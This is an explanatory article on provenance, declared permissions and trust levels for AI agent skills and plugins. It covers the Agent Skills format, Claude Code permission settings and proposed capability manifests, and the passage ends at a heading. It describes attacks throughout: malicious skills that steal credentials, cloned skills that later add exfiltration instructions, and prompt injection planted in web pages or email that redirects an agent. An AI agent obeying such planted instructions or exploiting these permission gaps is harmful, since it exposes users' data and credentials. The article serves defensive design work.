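# Trust metadata for agent skills and plugins: provenance, declared permissions and trust levels

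## Agent skills, plugins and what a runtime knows when it loads one

An agent skill is a folder of files that gives an AI agent instructions for one kind of task. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other software. The runtime is the program that loads the skills and carries out or refuses the actions the model requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*, the aim was for a skill written for Claude to work just as well in other companies' systems.

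For example, a skill that writes release notes might run git to find out what has changed, write a summary to CHANGELOG.md, and publish it through a web service at api.example.com. These steps use the developer's existing access to files, the command line and an account on the web service, but the skill's instructions may come from a stranger. To let the skill do any of this without asking for approval, a runtime needs some evidence about the skill, and the skill format supplies only a little.

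### Adoption and governance

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic donated the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded the year before. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms have integrated skills, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. It also reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

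The last two figures both come from skills.sh, a single registry (a service that lists and distributes skills) run by the web-hosting company Vercel, according to Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own post of the same day. They therefore leave out other registries and companies' private libraries, and the number of installations is not the number of users. *Skills Night* (Qu, 2026) reported 69,000 skills and 2 million installations on skills.sh in February 2026. If both posts count the same way, skills grew about fifteenfold in eight months and installations about 140-fold.

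Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Their proposed roadmap starts with versioned releases, a formal procedure for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out that the specification had no version number when it was transferred. The maker of a runtime therefore cannot state which version of the format it follows, and any description of the format needs a date. The details below are as of 24 October 2026.

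### What the folder contains and when the agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a block of named fields, the frontmatter, and continues with the instructions themselves, on whose form the specification places no restrictions. Beside it the publisher may add scripts, reference documents, templates and anything else. For the release-notes skill the file could look like this:

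```markdown
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from the git history, updates
  CHANGELOG.md and publishes the result. Use when the user asks
  for release notes or a changelog.
license: Apache-2.0
compatibility: Requires git, Python and access to api.example.com
metadata:
  author: example-org
  version: "1.2.0"
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Read
---

1. Run `git log` from the last tag and group the commits by type.
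2. Add the new entry at the top of CHANGELOG.md.
3. Run scripts/publish.py to send the entry to api.example.com.
```

An agent does not read all of this at once. Text takes up room in a model's working memory, which engineers measure in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and a user may have dozens of skills installed. The specification therefore divides loading into three stages:

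1. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
2. When the model decides that a task calls for a particular skill, it activates the skill and loads the whole body of SKILL.md. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens and 500 lines.
3. The agent opens the other files only when the work requires them.

Fifty skills therefore use roughly 5,000 tokens at startup, whereas loading fifty full-length bodies could use 250,000. The saving creates a security risk, because the model chooses the release-notes skill based on two fields that the publisher wrote, without the three numbered steps or publish.py in its context. The specification also doesn't require the agent to read a script before running it.

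The runtime is in a better position than the model to inspect the folder, because the whole folder is on disk after installation. The runtime can list, scan or fingerprint every file before the model reads any of them. The format does not require these checks, so the runtime's developers decide whether to include them.

### The six fields

| Field | Required | Form |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens; must match the folder's name |
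| `description` | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | No | Name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
| `compatibility` | No | Up to 500 characters on the environment the skill needs |
| `metadata` | No | Any pairs of text keys and text values |
| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools separated by spaces; experimental |

The runtime can check that a skill's name follows the spelling rules, but it cannot identify the owner from the name, because the rules do not tie names to owners and a second publisher can release another `release-notes`. The description matters most in practice because the model uses it to select skills. The publisher also writes it to promote the skill, and claiming a wide range of uses will probably get the skill activated more often. The licence covers how people may copy and change the files and does not affect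 what the skill does when it runs.

The `compatibility` field comes closest to stating what the release-notes skill needs from outside. A person reading the example can tell that the skill contacts api.example.com. But the value is plain English, like the specification's own sample, "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet", and a program cannot reliably turn such a sentence into a rule that permits one host and blocks the rest. The `allowed-tools` field is more exact. It lists the tools that the skill may use without an approval prompt, in runtimes that support the field. In the example it covers git and reading files, but it does not cover writing to CHANGELOG.md or running the publishing script.

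The remaining field, `metadata`, names an author and a version in the example. The specification shows the same two keys in its sample but does not define them, so another publisher may write `publisher` or `release` instead, or leave both out. The values are just text that somebody typed. Anyone can put `author: example-org` into a file, and a publisher can rewrite publish.py completely and leave the version at 1.2.0.

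The format has no dedicated field for the publisher, the version, a file hash or a trust level. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes when any byte of the file changes. A runtime can easily compute a hash, but it has no published value to compare it with, and no signature to give it reason to believe that such a value came from the publisher. Without these, the runtime cannot establish that the folder on the disk is the one a reviewer looked at last month, or that two folders called `release-notes` at version 1.2.0 hold the same files. The project's validation tool, skills-ref, checks only that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules, so a skill that steals passwords can pass.

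### Plugins

A skill often depends on a tool that it does not contain. For example, the release-notes skill could publish through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server instead of a script. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside services and data. A plugin is an installable package that holds both the skill and the server. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, give the example of a weekly report skill and the server that queries the database behind the report, neither of which is much use without the other.

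Each agent product used to have its own packaging. On 6 August 2026 a group of companies published a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as its partners, with Google joining the same day. A plugin in this format is a folder containing plugin.json, a subfolder of skills, an mcp.json that lists the servers, and optional folders for individual products. Publishers can put hooks in these product folders. Hooks are scripts that run when a certain event occurs in the agent, whether or not the model has chosen a skill.

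A plugin can therefore reach further than a skill, yet its manifest (the structured record that accompanies the package) can contain even less. @IT's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」* (2026) prints a working plugin.json with only two lines, the address of the format's schema and the plugin's name. The Agent Plugins project deliberately standardises only the parts that can move between products and leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each product. The skill and plugin formats are also governed separately, so a publisher field added to the skill format would not carry over to plugin.json. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, stresses that the plugin format is not a project of the Agentic AI Foundation.

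### Borrowed access, and the gap between installation and use

A skill has no account or password of its own. When the model follows the release-notes instructions, git runs as the developer, and publish.py can open any file the developer can open unless the runtime confines it. According to JFrog (2026), a company that sells software supply-chain security tools, skills and plugins enter firms through Git, Slack, marketplaces and zip files, each runs with the developer's permissions and credentials, and it is often unclear who installed it or whether anyone approved it. JFrog was announcing a product that detects such files, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the format itself explains why skills run with the developer's permissions.

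Installing a skill from skills.sh takes one command that names the owner and the repository, according to the registry's front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*. An installer could use that command to record where the files came from, which SKILL.md does not include. If a colleague sends the skill as a zip file, the installer has no such information to record.

The model determines whether to activate a skill, perhaps weeks after it was installed. The user may never have seen the skill before. For example, on Claude's team and enterprise plans, administrators can push skills to everyone in the organisation, though individuals can switch them off. Consent at installation is therefore a poor guide to what someone would agree to when the agent is about to publish under their name.

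Figures from the security company Ox Security suggest that attackers act after a skill is installed rather than during installation. Its researchers examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including skills and packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, none of the skills they flagged as suspicious ran code during installation, so a scanner that monitors only installation would have missed them all. Of these skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which insert an attacker's commands into text that the model will read, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

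The gap may also disappear. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that lets an MCP server supply skills directly. @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026) explains that these skills change whenever the server does and that the user installs nothing separately. This removes the installation step, the one point at which a person might have inspected the skill.

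### Malicious skills

The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign against users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 335 of them used the same trick. Each posed as a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube video summariser, and had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told users to install something first. Mac users were told to copy a script from a website and paste it into the Terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that collects passwords and other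 data. Windows users were told to download an archive that contained a keylogger.

The bait was a paragraph in the documentation, and every frontmatter field could have been valid. Tighter limits on the agent would not have stopped the Mac version, because users ran the command themselves, outside the runtime. Evidence about the publisher, or a reviewer who read the instructions, would have been more likely to catch the attack. Some of the other skills that Koi found were more typical malware, which hid a backdoor inside working code or sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address.

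Later counts are broader. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), issued in May, reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, after its researchers had discarded many false alarms. JFrog's October announcement repeats that figure. It would be about one in a thousand of the million skills on skills.sh in October, far below Koi's 12%, but the comparison is weak because the malicious skills were counted at least five months before the total, the registries differ, and skills.sh had grown enormously in between.

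Counts of skills are also a poor measure of exposure. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs uncovered on skills.sh. The attackers cloned existing skills under similar names, kept the clones harmless until users had installed them, and then added instructions to steal keys and credentials. One family of clones was installed more than 1.7 million times, including repeat installations by the same people. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity's warning, but copies already on users' machines remained until someone deleted them by hand.

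### Three questions for a trust record

A trust record for a skill has to cover three things: where the skill came from, what permissions it declares, and what anyone has checked. Each needs different evidence, and good evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another.

For the release-notes skill, origin means a publisher whose identity someone else can confirm, a source repository, a version and the exact files. This information would expose a clone under a similar name, but it would not reveal that a genuine publisher's script uploads the whole repository when uploading a changelog entry would be enough.

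The request lists what the skill needs to do: run git, write one file and contact one host. A runtime can compare this list with what the skill then attempts and with what the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) will allow. An impostor can submit an equally modest list, and the list does not grant any permissions by itself.

Checking covers automatic scans, human review and tests, each recorded with a date and the name of whoever did it. Its value depends on the other two answers, because a reviewer who approved version 1.2.0 approved particular files with a particular purpose. If the record does not identify those files by their hashes, a publisher can change publish.py the next day and keep the approval.

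## Requesting, granting and limiting permissions

The same list of permissions in a skill's manifest can be a request, a pre-approval or a limit, and the runtime has to handle each differently. A request states what the skill needs but grants nothing. A pre-approval lets the listed actions run without an approval prompt. A limit forbids everything not on the list.

### One line, three readings

The release-notes skill contains this line:

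```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Read
```

The `Bash` tool runs shell commands, and `Bash(git:*)` covers every command that begins with the word git. The `Read` tool reads files, and because no path follows it, it covers any file. Suppose the skill's instructions also tell the agent to fetch a web page, perhaps to copy the style of another project's release notes. Fetching pages usually requires a separate tool, which is not on the line.

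| Reading | `git log` | Fetching the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Runs only if the operator or the user grants it | The skill did not ask for it, so the operator's policy decides, and the runtime can report the mismatch |
| Pre-approval | Runs without a prompt | Gets the runtime's usual treatment, normally a prompt |
| Limit | May run, but may still need approval | The runtime refuses, even if the user would have agreed |

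Mistaking a pre-approval for a limit is dangerous because the skill can still attempt any action, and can now run git without asking, while the user believes it can only run git and read files.

Even if this line truly limited the skill, the skill could still use the network, because `Bash(git:*)` covers `git push`, which can send the repository's contents to another server.

### The specification and the guides

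In the standard, the field pre-approves the tools it lists, and it is still experimental. Agent Skills warns that support may vary between agents, so a publisher cannot rely on it having the same effect in all of them. The standard has no field for limiting permissions. The field's name probably adds to the confusion, since a list of "allowed" tools suggests that all others are forbidden.

Some third-party guides, such as Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools*, present the allowed-tools field as a safety boundary. *Allowed Tools* gives the example of a skill that writes commit messages and lists two git commands, and says the agent will block any attempt to use the tools for writing and editing files. It also advises against leaving the field out of shared skills, saying that the skill would then have full access. In a runtime that follows the specification, this advice has the opposite effect, because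 a skill without the field has no pre-approvals and each tool the publisher adds to it can only reduce the number of prompts.

SkillShield (2026), an unofficial guide, states that a skill listing only git could send data out through commits and modify git hooks, but could not directly execute arbitrary code or reach files outside git repositories. Those limits assume that the field restricts the skill to the tools it lists. The limit on code execution is also hard to reconcile with the ability to modify git hooks, which are scripts that git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. A skill that can modify them can get code executed. Claude with Skills, another unofficial guide, correctly describes the listed tools as pre-approved.

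### What the field does in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one of the runtimes that support the field. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, Claude can use the tools listed in the field without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. The grant ends when the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Claude can still call all other tools, and the user's permission settings determine which of those calls need approval.

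The grant covers the whole turn, including actions outside the skill's own steps. If the model reads, during that turn, a web page that contains a planted git command, the pre-approval covers that command too.

The mode in which the operator runs the agent then determines what happens to the web page. In the default mode, Claude Code asks for permission unless another rule already decides. Anthropic also documents a `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any call that would have caused a prompt, and a `bypassPermissions` mode, which approves almost everything. Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can set an option called `allowed_tools`. Like the skill publisher's similarly named field, it pre-approves tools, but the operator sets it. Anthropic warns that an agent with only `Read` on this list can still run shell commands and write files in `bypassPermissions` mode.

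An operator can come close to limiting an agent to a short list of pre-approved actions by combining that list with `dontAsk`. Actions that never need approval still run, though, including reading files in the working directory and running read-only shell commands.

These exceptions also make the release-notes line unnecessary in Claude Code. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* includes read-only forms of git among the commands that Claude Code runs without a prompt in every mode. `git log` therefore needs no pre-approval, except when written in a few unusual ways, and neither does reading the project's files. The line makes a difference only for actions the skill doesn't need, such as `git push`, `git reset --hard` and access to files elsewhere on the developer's disk.

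Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field does act as a limit, removing the named tools until the user's next message. It is Claude Code's own extension, though, and Anthropic rejects uploads to claude.ai and its Skills API if the frontmatter contains anything beyond the six standard fields. A publisher who wants one file for every platform can therefore include a pre-approval but not a limit. The field also works by tool name, so removing the web-fetching tool does little if the agent can still use the shell to download the same page with `curl`.

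### What accepting the trust dialog changes

Developers often get skills without installing them, because a skill stored in a project's repository is copied along with the project. The first time someone opens such a project in Claude Code, they see a dialog for choosing whether to trust the folder.

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* stated that a project skill's `allowed-tools` field took effect only after the user accepted the workspace trust dialog, just like the permission rules in the project's settings file. By 24 November, the same page read: "Workspace trust doesn't gate this field." Claude Code now applies the field even when a script starts Claude Code with no user present, in a folder that nobody has trusted. Either the software changed or Anthropic corrected its description. In both cases, the dialog does not protect against a repository's pre-approvals,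 and guides such as Claude with Skills that still describe accepting it as what activates the field are out of date.

If a project's skill folder also contains a plugin manifest, Claude Code still loads it as a plugin, with its own hooks and MCP servers, only after the user accepts the dialog. In August, Anthropic told users to review project skills before trusting a repository. In November, it moved the review earlier, telling them to check the `allowed-tools` lines before running Claude Code there.

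Dynamic context injection makes the change matter more. This feature lets a skill include shell commands that Claude Code runs while preparing the skill's text, before the model reads it. Claude Code never asks the user to approve these commands. If the permission rules do not allow one, Claude Code normally abandons the skill. The documented way to avoid this is to pre-approve the command in `allowed-tools`, so the same publisher can write both the command and its approval.

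### When publishers approve their own skills

The main objection to `allowed-tools` is that it lets skill authors approve their own work. Anthropic acknowledges that a skill can give itself broad tool access. The ClawHavoc attackers could have added a line to each of their skills that pre-approved every shell command.

There is still a reasonable case for the field. Many skills come from the developer who uses them or from a colleague, and the field then saves people from approving their own routine commands. The permission it grants lasts for one turn, and any user rule that denies an action or requires a prompt for it takes precedence. But with a stranger's skill, those rules protect only against actions the user anticipated.

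A better arrangement treats whatever the publisher writes as a request. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, published in September 2026, argues that a skill should never grant authority to itself and that the host must intersect the request with what the operator permits. grith sells software that enforces such restrictions, so it has an interest in the argument, but the rule does not depend on its product. With denials added, it is:

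```text
E = (R ∩ P) \ D
```

R is the set of actions the skill requests, P is the set the operator's policy permits for it, and D is the set denied by anyone with the authority to deny them. E, the effective grant, is the set of actions the skill may take without asking.

Suppose a new version of the release-notes skill also wants to push its changes to the team's git server, while the company has banned all publishing until Monday:

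- R = {run `git log`, write CHANGELOG.md, connect to api.example.com, run `git push`}
- P = {run `git log`, write CHANGELOG.md, write files in docs/, connect to api.example.com}
- D = {connect to api.example.com}

The intersection of R and P contains `git log`, CHANGELOG.md and the connection. Removing D leaves E = {run `git log`, write CHANGELOG.md}.

The publisher asked for `git push`, but the operator never agreed to it, so the runtime must at least ask the user. The operator would have let the skill write in docs/, but the skill did not request it, so it won't already have permission if an attacker later slips in an instruction to change those files. grith would have the runtime refuse such undeclared actions outright. The publisher requested the connection to api.example.com and the operator allowed it, but because of the ban, the runtime should still refuse it without prompting the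 user.

The rule does not penalize publishers for requesting too much. A publisher who requests every permission receives P minus D, the operator's full allowance, but no more. The intersection therefore gives little protection if an operator writes one generous policy for all skills, so P needs to vary with how much the operator knows about the skill.

Claude Code's default behaviour is closer to a union. If A is the set of actions that the user's rules allow and K is the set for which they require a prompt, the actions that these rules and the skill's line let through are roughly:

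```text
(R ∪ A) \ (D ∪ K)
```

Here R is what the skill lists in `allowed-tools`. The list adds to the user's permissions, whereas an intersection would keep only the entries those permissions already allow. If the skill lists `Bash(git:*)` and the user's settings have no rule about `git push`, the push runs without a prompt. Under the intersection rule it would not, because P excludes any action that the operator's policy doesn't mention.

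To apply the intersection, a runtime must compare the actions that rules cover, not their text, since `Bash(git:*)` and `Bash(git log *)` are different strings that cover many of the same commands. The next section describes vocabularies that make this comparison possible. The runtime must also identify which skill caused each action. grith admits that its software cannot do this yet. It monitors the whole Claude session and cannot trace a particular command to the release-notes skill.

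### Labels on MCP tools

MCP servers raise the same problem. A server describes its own tools to the agent and can attach annotations, which are labels such as "read-only". A runtime could prompt the user less often by letting tools labelled read-only run without approval. But whoever wrote the server also wrote the labels, and a tool labelled read-only could still publish release notes. The June 2025 edition of the MCP specification requires clients (the software that connects to servers) to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

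Claude Code gives much more weight to labels that call for caution than to labels that suggest a tool is safe. Anthropic explains that a server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code then asks the user even if an allow rule covers the tool. In plan mode, where Claude is supposed to explore without changing anything, calls to tools labeled read-only still go to a second model for review unless an allow rule approves them. If the operator has switched the review off, they go to the application's own approval step.

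This asymmetry is sensible and applies equally to skills. A dishonest publisher gains little by labelling a skill as needing extra supervision, so a runtime can accept that label from anyone, though it will cause some unnecessary prompts. A label that reduces supervision needs support from someone other than its author. In the set notation, publishers may add to D but not to P.

Claude Code's allow rules for MCP follow a similar principle. A rule may use a wildcard to cover the tools of one server, but it must name the server. Claude Code ignores a rule that would approve the tools of all servers at once. The operator has to decide about each server, and a tool's label cannot replace that decision.

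### Centrally managed policies

In a company, individual developers are often not the right people to define P and D, so Claude Code has managed settings, which an organisation deploys to every developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, these take precedence over user, project and command-line settings. For a few security-sensitive settings, however, a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

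The most relevant one for self-approval is `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. When an organisation turns it on, Claude Code ignores the `allowed-tools` line in project and personal skills, and the tools go through the organisation's rules and the normal prompts. Developers can type `/status` to see which skills have lost their pre-approvals. For the release-notes skill, an administrator could write:

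```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(./CHANGELOG.md)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)", "WebFetch"]
  }
}
```

In the default mode, `git log` runs because it is read-only, the edit to CHANGELOG.md runs because the organisation allows it, and publish.py triggers a prompt. Claude Code refuses `git push` and the web-fetching tool. These rules solve the problem of self-approval, but they are coarser than the intersection rule. The permission to edit CHANGELOG.md applies to every skill, and to the agent when it is not using a skill, whether or not anyone requested it. According to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a configuration tool from a security company, the setting also blocks users' own ask and deny rules along with their allow rules, so careful developers cannot use them to add restrictions.

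Once the developer approves publish.py, the script can contact any host despite the ban on WebFetch, because the ban applies to Claude's web-fetching tool and not to programs that open their own connections. Anthropic warns that rules for files likewise don't apply to a Python script that opens a file itself, and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts shell commands and every process they start. Patterns for shell commands are also fragile. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to confine `curl` to GitHub fails to match if the command contains an extra space or puts an option before the address.

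Organisations can also restrict where plugins come from with the setting `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which lists the marketplaces (catalogues of plugins) from which users may install. According to PromptArmor, there is no restriction if the setting is undefined, an empty list blocks every marketplace, and Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and when a plugin is installed or updated. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot in VS Code and on the command line. Copilot fetches it automatically for anyone whose licence comes from the company's Business or Enterprise account.

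The settings cover different routes, so an organisation usually needs more than one:

| Claude Code setting | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `strictKnownMarketplaces` | The marketplaces that plugins may come from | Skills that someone copies into a personal or project folder |
| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, applied to skills | Skills from outside plugins | What an approved plugin's skills do |
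| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Permission rules from users and projects, and many skills' pre-approvals | Actions that a user approves at the prompt |
| `disableSkillShellExecution` | Commands that run while a skill loads | Commands that the model runs afterwards |

The first two work best together. With both in place, a developer can still copy a project containing a malicious skill, but Claude Code will not load the skill because it did not come from a plugin in an approved marketplace.

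Administrators also have to check that a policy applies in every product. They can deliver managed settings as a file, through the company's device-management system, or from the admin console on claude.ai. But Anthropic notes that Claude Code never fetches the console's settings when it runs inside Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. In Cowork sessions on the user's own machine, Claude Code reads the policy stored on the device by default. In remote sessions, there is no device policy to read. The claude.ai service applies the console's marketplace lists itself in all these cases. A company that manages everything from the console therefore keeps its restrictions on plugin sources in Cowork, but a console rule against `git push` would not apply to the agent.

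## How to write down what a skill needs to do

A runtime can intersect a skill's request with the operator's policy only if both are written in terms it can compare. The skill format offers only free text and tool names, and the tool names are too coarse. `Read` doesn't specify a path and, as grith points out, `Bash(git:*)` doesn't specify a repository, remote server or credentials.

Permission to run Python is broader still, because it covers whatever the script does. The release-notes skill needs Python only to run publish.py, but the line `Bash(python3:*)` would also cover a script that searches the home directory for passwords and uploads them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found scripts in 3,574 of 31,132 skills (11.5%), and about half of the skills with scripts included Python. Skills without scripts can pose the same problem, because their instructions can tell the agent to write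 a script and run it.

Tool names also give an operator little basis for treating one skill differently from another. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, 100 of which have a completed `allowed-tools` field. Among those, 99 list file reading, 94 list a shell and 92 list file writing.

### Nine capabilities and the question of undoing

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a manifest in which the publisher lists every capability the skill will use, chosen from a fixed vocabulary of nine. Each capability names a kind of action and its target.

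| Capability | What it covers | Use in the release-notes skill |
|---|---|---|
| `net.egress(host)` | Connecting to a host | api.example.com |
| `fs.read(path)` | Reading files under a path | The git history and CHANGELOG.md |
| `fs.write.rev(path)` | A write that the runtime can roll back | CHANGELOG.md, if the runtime makes the edit |
| `fs.write.irrev(path)` | Deleting, overwriting or truncating a file | CHANGELOG.md, if a script makes the edit |
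| `tool.invoke(name)` | Calling a tool registered with the agent | None |
| `spawn.proc(cmd)` | Starting another program | git and Python |
| `publish(channel, …)` | Posting to an external channel | The finished release notes |
| `pay(token, amount)` | Transferring money or something like it | None |
| `mutate.schema(target)` | Changing the structure of a database or configuration | None |

A reversible write can go ahead without a person's approval, but an irreversible one may need it, depending on how thoroughly someone has verified the skill. The runtime tells them apart by checking which route it used for the write, without studying the file system. A write is reversible if it went through the runtime's own buffer, which holds a change in memory until the runtime commits or discards it. A write by any other route is irreversible.

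The same edit to CHANGELOG.md can therefore fall under either capability. The runtime can restore the old text if the agent used the runtime's editing tool, but not if publish.py changed the file directly. A publisher who writes one manifest for many runtimes cannot know which of them have such a buffer, and would probably have to declare both capabilities. Metere's table is also somewhat confusing because it lists overwriting as irreversible, although an overwrite that passes through the buffer is reversible under the rule in the text.

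The vocabulary has no term for secrets or environment variables, so the manifest could not show that publish.py uses an access token. Metere presents the nine terms as a minimum, which runtimes may extend by raising the version of the manifest format. A runtime refuses to load a skill that declares a capability it does not recognize. This is safe, but if a publisher adopts a new term, users with older runtimes cannot load the skill.

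Metere also gives two rules for actions missing from the manifest. The runtime denies them in the paper's definition of the vocabulary, but the approval procedure lets a person decide whether to allow an undeclared irreversible action. The manifest limits what a skill can do only if the runtime denies every undeclared action.

### Groups, protection levels and permission entries

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer list, modelled on Android's permission system. It has eight groups: Storage, Code Repository, Network, Execution, Hardware, System, Secrets and Agent Ecosystem. Agent Ecosystem covers tools, subagents (other agents that the first agent gives tasks to), text loaded into the model's context, and the agent's own permission settings. The groups contain 21 types of protected object, such as a file or a commit, and each object has its own permissions.

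Every permission has a protection level: normal, dangerous, system or, for some access to secrets, redact. For example, reading commits is normal, creating one is dangerous, and pushing one to a server is system, but `Bash(git:*)` covers all three actions.

Some actions are harder to classify. Reading source code is normal and reading a file is dangerous, but CHANGELOG.md sits in a source repository without being source code. Sending the release notes to api.example.com could count as posting to the web (dangerous) or as calling an external API (system). The manifest of an email skill in the researchers' tests declares both, and the release-notes skill would probably have to declare both too.

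A SkillGuard manifest is a list of permission entries. Written in its grammar, an entry for the changelog could look like this (the values are illustrative):

```json
{
  "capability": "file.write",
  "effect": "confirm",
  "priority": 10,
  "constraints": {
    "workspace_only": true,
    "resource_scope": ["CHANGELOG.md"]
  }
}
```

`capability` names the action independently of any agent's tools. SkillGuard translates each agent's tool names into this vocabulary, so the entry means the same in Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI even if their editing tools have different names. `effect` is allow, confirm (ask the user) or deny, and `priority` settles conflicts between entries that match the same action. `constraints` narrow the entry, for example to the project folder or certain paths, or exclude commands that match a pattern. If the user approves an action for the rest of the session,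 SkillGuard copies the constraints into the approval, so approving one changelog edit does not allow edits anywhere on the disk.

Publishers could use `"effect": "allow"` to approve their own skills, as they can with `allowed-tools`. SkillGuard's design limits the damage by still asking the user about dangerous permissions. The researchers wrote the manifests for the experiments themselves, so no publisher could abuse the field. With third-party manifests, a runtime should use the operator's effect unless the publisher's is stricter.

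Although the grammar supports constraints, SkillGuard's network permissions do not yet distinguish between hosts. Pan and colleagues noticed this gap when an instruction planted in the email skill told the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Forwarding needs the same two network permissions as ordinary sending, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Pan and colleagues recommend limits by domain or web address. These would catch a script that uploads files to an unknown server, but probably not this attack, because the forwarded mail would leave through the same email service. Stopping the attack would require a limit on recipients.

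### Files, processes, hosts and secrets

grith's proposal has only four categories, but each entry must name a concrete resource. Files appear as paths, with reading and writing listed separately; processes as the names of programs; hosts with a port number; and secrets by name. The company's sample lets a skill read `src/**`, write to `generated/**`, start `python3` and `git`, connect to `api.x.com:443` and use a secret called `X_API_TOKEN`. It is a sketch in a vendor's blog post. grith's own software does not read SKILL.md, let alone enforce such a list.

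A process entry for `git` also allows `git push`, as a tool name would. But the file and network entries apply to any program the skill starts, so a push to a server that is not on the list fails. The format does not record whether an action can be undone, and it does not distinguish between downloading a page from a host and publishing one there.

| | Metere | Pan and colleagues | grith |
|---|---|---|---|
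| Files | Path, and whether the runtime can undo a write | Type of object, with optional path limits | Path, for reading or writing |
| Network | Host | Kind of request | Host and port |
| Programs | Command | Kind of execution, with optional forbidden patterns | Name of the program |
| Secrets | No term | A group of their own | Name of each secret |
| Irreversible actions | Separate capabilities | Not marked as such | Not marked |

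Kernex, a library for loading skills, already implements a format much like grith's, with lists of files, network hosts, environment variables and commands. It warns the user about requests for sensitive paths such as `~/.ssh`, variables with TOKEN or SECRET in their names, and access to every host.

The warnings in version 0.4.0 show how easily a program can misjudge a list of resources. Kernex never checks the commands, so a skill can request `bash`, or `npx`, which downloads and runs packages, without triggering a warning. One of the library's own tests even counts a request that includes `npx` as low-risk. Yet an entry that denies access to `~/.ssh` triggers the warning about access to `~/.ssh`.

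### How much of what skills mention SkillGuard can name

Of the three vocabularies, only SkillGuard's comes with a test against real skills. Pan and colleagues took 20 skills from each of the 63 categories on SkillsMP, a large marketplace: the ten with the most stars and ten chosen at random. Two authors independently read each of the 1,260 skills and marked every passage instructing the agent to act on a particular resource. They wrote down each resource without consulting their list, then matched it to the list.

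They found at least one protected object in 784 skills (62%) and excluded the other 476, which contained no instruction involving one. Of the 1,408 mentions in the 784 skills, 1,407 (99.93%) matched one of the 21 object types, and all fitted one of the eight groups. Files made up 26% of the mentions, source code 17% and external APIs 9%. The list also includes cameras, microphones, shell start-up files and the agent's own policy settings, but none of the skills mentioned them.

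The coverage figure is good evidence that the vocabulary is missing few broad types, but not that the types are specific enough. A vocabulary containing only the word "resource" would have scored 100%, and "file" covers both CHANGELOG.md and a payroll spreadsheet. The people who judged the matches had also designed the list. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.662 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable, but it means they often differed about what a skill's text requires.

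The study also measured only the text of skills, not their behavior. At most 45 of the 1,260 skills (3.6%) mentioned secrets. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine complete skill folders, including scripts, and found signs of credential access in 13% of 6,309 listings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only part of the second sample came from SkillsMP and a model's judgment is not proof of access. Still, a script can read a token that SKILL.md never mentions, and a study of instructions would miss that.

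### A declaration for the release-notes skill

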